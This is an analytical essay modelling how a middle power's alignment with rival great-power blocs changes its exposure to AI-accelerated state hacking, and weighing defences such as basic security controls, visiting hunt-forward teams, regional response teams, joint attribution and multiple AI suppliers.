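Even in the best case, the ally suffers more intrusions than it did before AI. Tripling the attempts doesn't change the order of the three positions, because it multiplies intrusions equally in all three. Defensive access increases the ally's advantage, and equal help from B nearly removes it.

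CISA guidance supports the choice to raise the number of attempts and hold success rates constant. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, describes CISA's finding that AI agents let attackers reach more organisations by more routes, using the same methods against the same weaknesses. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, predicts that the success rate will also rise because victims have less time to react. If the success rate for the uncommitted country rose from 15% to 20%, it would suffer 27 intrusions a year instead of 20.25.

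The example also assumes that AI increases attempts by the same proportion everywhere. If easier hacking mostly leads states to attack targets they used to consider too minor, attempts on the uncommitted country might quadruple while attempts on the ally only triple, which would again give 27.

### Adding harm

So far every intrusion has counted the same, but a wiped power grid does far more damage than a stolen trade paper. Suppose each intrusion in the first table is a theft that costs the country $20 million. Suppose also that an attack that wipes the grid would cost $3 billion, and that its yearly chance is 2% for a member of either bloc and 0.5% for the uncommitted country. The chance is higher for members because each bloc prepares mainly for war against the other's members.

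| Position | Thefts | Expected grid damage | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's ally | $90 million | $60 million | $150 million |
| Uncommitted | $135 million | $15 million | $150 million |
| B's partner | $144 million | $60 million | $204 million |

The ally no longer has an advantage, because its expected losses and the uncommitted country's both total $150 million. But over ten years, the ally has about an 18% chance of losing its grid at least once, compared with about 5% for the uncommitted country. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* notes that decision-makers may want to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount as well as the expected harm. A government that could absorb steady losses but couldn't survive a long blackout would have good reason to prefer the uncommitted position here.

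With AI, the result again depends on defensive access. If AI triples the thefts and the chance of a grid attack, and that access makes no difference, the ally's and the uncommitted country's losses both total $450 million. If access halves the ally's thefts, its total falls to $315 million.

### Which inputs decide the answer

One way to find which inputs matter is to ask how far each would have to change, on its own, to make the ally and the uncommitted country equally exposed. This table uses the pre-AI figures and counts only theft.

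| Input | In the example | Value that makes the two equal |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate against the ally | 10% | 15% |
| B's attempts on the ally | 40 | About 62 |
| A's attempts on the uncommitted country | 20 | 5 |
| Cost of a theft from the ally | $20 million | $30 million |

None of these changes is far-fetched. A theft from the ally could easily cost more, because its files include secrets that A has shared.

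The success rate matters most, and analysts have very little data for estimating it. One of the few published figures comes from Switzerland. On 24 November 2026 the Swiss NCSC reported the country's first intrusions by AI agents and wrote that every attack it knew of had succeeded. *Swiss cyber chief* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two days later the NCSC's director, Florian Schütz, counted five attacks, of which four had succeeded, including two of the three against operators of critical infrastructure. Nobody has explained the change or identified the attackers.

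Four out of five is probably far too high as a general rate, because organisations that block an attack often don't notice or report it. If 20 other organisations had stopped the same attackers without reporting it, the rate would be 4 in 25, or 16%. At the other extreme, the Maharashtra police's count for May 2025 implies a rate of 0.01%. An estimate based on either figure would be precise but meaningless.

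A's attempts are the next weakest input if A is the American bloc, because so few Western operations become public. The figures of 20 against the uncommitted country and 40 against B's partner would then be little better than guesses. B's attempts are better documented if B resembles China or Russia. The fall from 10% to 5% makes the ally's lead look as large as it does, but it is the least supported number in the example, because nobody has published a measurement of how far defensive access reduces successful intrusions.

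Where data are missing, the analyst has to ask experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which experts give a best guess and a range for each input, which is designed to reduce overconfidence. When they estimate the number of attempts, they have to consider both that AI lets existing attackers try more often and that it lets less skilled ones start. The procedure also saves effort on inputs that AI can hardly change, such as the success rate of attacks on a neglected ministry if 95% of attempts already succeed.

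Suppose the experts estimate that 7% to 15% of intrusion attempts succeed against the ally and 10% to 20% succeed against the uncommitted country. Before AI, the ally would suffer between 3.2 and 6.8 intrusions a year and the uncommitted country between 4.5 and 9. Because the ranges overlap, the analyst should tell the cabinet that the ally probably suffers fewer intrusions but that the evidence is inconclusive.

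### Errors that spoil an assessment

Counting only public incidents can reverse the order of the three positions if, for example, one in four of B's intrusions becomes public but only one in fifty of A's.

| Position | Real intrusions a year | Public intrusions a year |
|---|---|---|
| A's ally | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Uncommitted | 6.75 | 1.0 |
| B's partner | 7.2 | 0.4 |

The country with the most intrusions now appears to have the fewest. An analyst can often spot this error because the number of recorded intrusions jumps when somebody starts looking for them. Guatemala announced in April 2025 that Chinese hackers had been inside its foreign ministry's systems from September 2022 to February 2025. A review with the US military found them, according to Diálogo Américas, a magazine published by US Southern Command, which oversees American forces in Latin America. A count of public incidents would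 have left out the intrusion for more than two years.

The intruders belonged to Nickel, the Chinese group whose websites Microsoft had seized nine months before the intrusion began. Diálogo Américas reports that American reviews also found intruders based in China in Paraguay in November 2024 and in Costa Rica that December. Costa Rica, unlike Guatemala and Paraguay, recognises Beijing. Three such discoveries in about five months may reflect where the Americans were looking more than a change in Chinese behaviour.

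Treating alignment as one number is also an error, because it can hide differences in how countries relate to each great power. Hungary, Italy and the Netherlands are all in NATO, so a score based on defence treaties would be the same for each. *Responding to China's Hybrid Threats* (Girardi, Jacq and colleagues, 2026) classes Hungary as aligning closely with China, Italy as hedging and the Netherlands as balancing against it. The study is from a Dutch think tank and received funding from Taiwan's representative office in the Netherlands.

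The invented country could accept A's defence agreement and B's mobile network. B would then have a reason to spy on it as an ally of A, and would have built the network that carries its messages. If that raised the success rate of B's 40 attempts to 20%, while A's five still succeeded 10% of the time, the country would suffer 8.5 intrusions a year. That is more than in any of the three original positions, even though a single alignment score would place the country near the middle. A single score may be misleading in this way if the answer changes when the analyst measures alignment by trade or technology instead of treaties.

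The third error, ignoring hacking by friendly countries, is easy to see in a finished assessment because no attempts are listed for the country's own bloc. Leaving out these attempts in the example gives 4 intrusions for A's ally, 6.75 for the uncommitted country and 6 for B's partner, so joining B wrongly appears safer than staying out. Russia may be a real case of a country hacked by its partners. The Latin American security expert Belisario Contreras told Diálogo Américas that, according to Russian researchers, most state hacking of Russia comes from North Korea and China, both Russian partners. The claim is second-hand and appeared in an American military magazine.

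A great power may also find it easier to hack its ally. If A's technicians help run the ally's networks, half of A's five attempts might succeed instead of a tenth. The ally's total would rise from 4.5 successful attempts to 6.5, almost as high as the uncommitted country's.

### Basic security at home

The ally and the uncommitted country face the same number of attempts, so the uncommitted country could gain the ally's advantage, without anyone's permission, by cutting the share of attempts that succeed against it from 15% to 10%.

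Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme provides the best evidence on basic security. It certifies organisations that apply five controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, access limits and malware protection. According to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme*, organisations with the controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. An independent evaluation that the government published cites a 2015 study in which the controls dealt with 99% of the weaknesses that attackers could reach from the internet.

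The 92% compares organisations that chose to get certified with organisations that didn't, and the first group was probably more careful to begin with. Insurance claims also miss most espionage, because a ministry has nothing to claim for when a foreign service reads its emails. Applying the 92% directly to the uncommitted country's success rate would cut its intrusions after AI from 20.25 a year to about 1.6, which is far too optimistic.

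The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* says the scheme was designed with internet attacks that use publicly known tools in mind. That excludes the most skilled state-backed groups at their best, but it fits ARTEX and similar AI agents fairly well. The Swiss NCSC found that such agents get in through weak passwords and known flaws. Basic security may therefore help more against the additional attempts that AI brings than against those a country already faced.

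The Swiss advice is to connect fewer systems to the internet, require a second proof of identity at login and install critical updates within 24 hours. Even 24 hours may be too slow. Major General Mike Fayers, who commands Britain's military cyber force, said that defenders used to have a few days to fix a weakness and now have "double-digit minutes" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK military 'hunt forces' look to track down cyber criminals*). Disconnecting systems that don't need to be online makes their security less dependent on fast updates.

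The drawbacks are domestic. Updates interrupt services, old equipment is expensive to replace, and ministers get little credit for an attack that didn't happen. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible British organisations, about 0.6%, held a certificate ten years after the scheme began. Voluntary certification could therefore take a long time to produce results.

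### Visiting defence teams

A country can invite a partner's military specialists to search its networks for intruders. US Cyber Command calls these missions "hunt forward" operations. Rudd (2026) told the Senate in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* that the command's teams had deployed more than a hundred times to over 30 countries, including more than two dozen missions in 2025.

Guatemala's case shows that outside help can find intruders a government has missed. Such a search reduces the harm from intrusions but not their number. If a visiting team halved the average time intruders stayed, and losses were proportional to that time, the uncommitted country's expected loss from theft after AI would fall from $405 million a year to about $200 million. Teams that take days or weeks to arrive can't do much about an AI agent that breaks in and copies files within hours.

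Seto, in *Hunt Forward Operations*, a study for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, cautions against judging these missions by the best-known one, which sent nearly 40 people to Ukraine between December 2021 and the end of February 2022. A country doesn't have to be a formal ally to host a team, since Ukraine and Zambia have both done so. Seto finds that Washington favours countries that its rivals or their proxies have seriously attacked, especially countries near those rivals. A country whose main problem is a neighbour friendly to the United States might wait a long time for a team.

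Hosting a team has political drawbacks, which may be why much of this work stays secret. By April 2025 the United States had publicly named only nine of about 30 host countries, all in Europe except Zambia. Some hosts prefer confidentiality, according to MeriTalk (2024).

The visitors learn a lot about the host's networks, and they come partly for their own benefit. Rudd told senators that the missions produce insights for the United States and restrict its adversaries. RUSI's *Integrating Hunt Forward Operations for Enhanced UK Cyber Campaigning* recommends that Britain use such missions to gather intelligence and prepare options for its own attacks. It also recommends a formal agreement with each host on how Britain may use what it learns, because a host that consents to a defensive search hasn't agreed to become a base for attacks. An uncommitted country should insist on such an agreement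 in writing. If B found out that A had planned an attack from the country's networks, B might increase its 25 attempts a year toward the 40 it makes against A's ally.

Britain now offers an alternative to American teams. Its force has more than 700 staff and sends people to consenting countries in Europe and Asia, though Fayers describes the purpose as protecting British military systems. Beijing or Moscow may see little difference, since Britain belongs to the American bloc, but choosing Britain would avoid giving Washington direct access.

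### Regional response teams

An uncommitted country may find it easier to accept help from a regional team than from a great power's soldiers. Moldova, whose constitution declares it neutral, has had help from two European schemes. In October 2024, experts from eight EU countries helped it check for weaknesses and monitor critical systems during a presidential election and a referendum on EU membership, according to PESCO, the EU's framework for joint defence projects. In July 2025, the Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1458* opened the EU Cybersecurity Reserve to Moldova. The reserve consists of vetted private companies that respond to major incidents, according to the EEAS's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks*. Ukraine gained access to it in 2026.

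So a neutral country can still get practical help, but PESCO's account of the 2024 mission doesn't show whether the team stopped any attacks. A quiet election could mean that the defence worked or that nobody tried very hard to attack it.

The help also comes with conditions. The Council checked that Moldova was keeping to its agreement on joining an EU digital programme, that it had prepared for serious incidents, and that the support was consistent with EU policy, according to the text of the Moldovan decision on Europalov, a Norwegian site about EU law. The Record reports that Ukraine was admitted the week after EU members agreed to open formal accession talks. Russia could reasonably read both decisions as steps towards the EU. The reserve doesn't help a middle power in Southeast Asia or Latin America, which would have to build something similar with its neighbours, including any that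 spy on it.

### Joint attribution

If only one government accuses a great power of hacking, it may face retaliation alone. Joining other governments spreads that risk, and their evidence makes the accusation harder to dismiss. The FBI's joint advisory *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (August 2025) attributed intrusions into telecoms, government, transport and military networks around the world to Chinese state-sponsored hackers. Defenders anywhere could use its technical details, whether or not their governments had signed it.

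There is little evidence that such statements deter attackers. Albania was attacked again two days after it blamed Iran, despite its allies' support. The statements can also cause diplomatic disputes in countries that were not involved. After Southern Command publicised the discovery of Chinese hackers in Paraguay, the Chinese and American embassies in Panama argued in public. Newsroom Panama's *Tensions Between Chinese and US Embassies in Panama Over Alleged Espionage* quotes the Chinese side accusing the United States of planting Chinese text in its own attacks to mislead investigators.

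Girardi and colleagues find that hedging countries mostly attribute attacks selectively and through diplomatic channels, while countries that openly confront China accuse it quickly and in public. They describe a dilemma between acting alone and acting as a group, which spreads the risk but leaves each member with less control. A hedging government could still help other defenders by joining technical warnings that accuse neither Beijing nor Washington. In December 2026, CISA and Canada's cyber agency published guidance of this kind, with advice on defending against tools such as ARTEX.

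### More than one supplier

A country can lose other foreign services without warning, as well as AI models. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) gives two examples. In 2022, Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection on the way to Russian ships because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his company's Starlink satellite service there. Nearly four years later, the imaging company Planet Labs withheld pictures of Iran and the surrounding war zone at the White House's request. Gupta grants that using several suppliers reduces this risk, but argues that it also makes it harder to hold anyone accountable, especially when all the suppliers come from one or two countries.

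If two suppliers each have a 5% chance of being cut off in a given year, and the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.25%. If both are American and a single order from Washington could stop them, the chance of losing both may be close to 5%. A second American supplier would still have helped in June 2026, because Washington's order covered only Anthropic's models.

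But a second supplier can make espionage easier. If each supplier also has a 5% chance a year of letting an intruder into the country's systems, using both raises the chance of at least one intrusion to 9.75%. The country also pays twice and needs staff who understand both products, and Washington and Beijing may each object to the other's supplier. A second supplier therefore makes more sense for a system that must keep running, such as power grid monitoring, than for one that stores secret documents.
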